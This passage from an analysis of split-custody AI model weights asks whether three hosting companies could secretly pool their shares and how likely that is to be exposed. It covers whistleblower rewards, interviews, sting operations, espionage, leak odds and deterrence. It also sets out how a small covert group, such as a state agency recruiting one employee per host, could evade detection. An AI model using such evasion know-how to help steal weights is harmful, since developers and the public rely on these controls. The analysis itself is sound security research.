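One channel is a reward for whistleblowers. Scher points to the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. If the hosting contracts set a penalty of $500 million for pooling, the first person to prove it could receive between $50 million and $150 million. The reward would work best if participants could also claim it, since they have the strongest evidence and each would have to worry that another might claim the money first.

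Regular private interviews could give hesitant employees a chance to talk. Suppose 40 people at a host have access to its share and four of them are in the plot. An inspector who interviews ten at random has a 70 per cent chance of meeting at least one of the four. If inspectors do this at all three hosts, the chance rises to 97 per cent. A participant may lie, but he would have to do so repeatedly and without contradicting the others.

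Scher also suggests sting operations. Someone posing as an employee of another host could propose pooling and see who reported the offer. This would test whether staff were willing to collude, but it would not reveal pooling that had already happened. It could also badly damage the developer's relationship with an honest host.

Inspections have a similar drawback, because demanding one amounts to an accusation. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets member states demand an inspection of any facility at short notice, and the host government may not refuse. Scher notes that no state has ever demanded one. A developer that depends on three companies to run its model may be just as reluctant to accuse one of them.

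Intelligence agencies do not need the hosts' permission. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article on the CIA's website, argues that AI will make human sources more important, partly because it will fill the information environment with noise and disinformation. But an agency would need a reason to recruit someone at a hosting company, and nothing in the protocol's records would give it one.

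### How likely the group is to stay silent

The secret could leak because pooling requires three companies that may be competitors to cooperate. A participant who falls out with the others can threaten to expose them, and a company under investigation has a strong reason to blame its partners. Any participant with a copy of the weights can also sell it, and the buyers need engineers and users, who can leave or leak files themselves. The number of people who know could grow from a dozen to hundreds within a few years, and the original twelve would have no control over most of them.

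The opposite view is that a careful organiser could involve far fewer people. A state intelligence service could recruit one employee at each host and buy the three shares separately. None would need to know about the others, and each could tell himself that a single share is useless. Only a few officers at the service would know it had rebuilt the model. The service could keep the model off the market and use it for work that was already secret. Small groups have kept secrets like this for decades. Crypto AG's owners did so even though several of the company's engineers knew something was wrong with its machines.

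A leak seems more likely when the receiving organisation wants to sell the model or use it widely, because each new customer or employee is another way for the evidence to get out. Long silence seems more likely when the recipient is a state agency with a limited use in mind. The developer would not know which case it was in, and could not tell the better-hidden one from honest hosting.

### When exposure comes after the model is out of date

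A frontier model does not stay ahead for long. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, were about four months behind the frontier. Anthropic believes the United States and its allies could gain a 12-to-24-month lead over Chinese developers by acting against chip smuggling and distillation. It has a commercial interest in those policies, so its figure is best read as an optimistic goal.

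Most of the channels are too slow to expose the pooling within the four-month lead. Even with a p of 0.005, the chance that 50 people expose it in that time is only 8 per cent, and for the original twelve it is 2 per cent. Over two years, the chances are 39 and 11 per cent. Computer espionage that companies discover has often lasted about as long as the whole lead, with a median of 122 days in Mandiant's investigations.

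The weights may keep some of their value after better models appear. Whoever has them can remove the safeguards, or search them for weaknesses that the developer's newer models share. Four months is also an average, and the gap may be wider for some skills, such as hacking.

Late exposure can still lead to penalties. Under US federal law, the owner of a trade secret has three years from discovery to sue, but prosecutors generally have five years from the crime. If pooling came to light after ten years, the developer might still be able to sue, but it could be too late to prosecute the people who first copied the shares. A host might also have gone out of business by then.

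The prospect of late exposure may deter some people from pooling weights. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with a commentary, makes this argument about whistleblowers in secret AI projects. It adds that participants may themselves worry that what they are building is dangerous.

How strongly this deters pooling again depends on p. Suppose pooling would earn the group $50 million and exposure would cost it $500 million. If its members care only about money and ignore the delay, they should refrain when the chance of exposure is above 10 per cent. For 50 people over ten years, a p of 0.005 puts the chance well above that. With a p of 0.000004, the penalty would have to be about $25 billion to deter them. People also tend to care less about a penalty that may come in ten years, especially if they expect to have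 left the company by then.

Exposure can also correct mistaken beliefs about who has what. If officials think a rival state trained an excellent model by itself, they will overestimate its researchers and probably its chip supply. They might then tighten export controls, when the actual weakness was at three hosting companies. A government that had agreed to limits on AI because it believed the weights were under joint control would also want to know that somebody had a complete copy.

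The developer may have the most practical use for the information. If it learns in 2030 that its hosts pooled their shares in 2027, it can do little about the 2027 model, but the same three companies may hold shares of its newest model.
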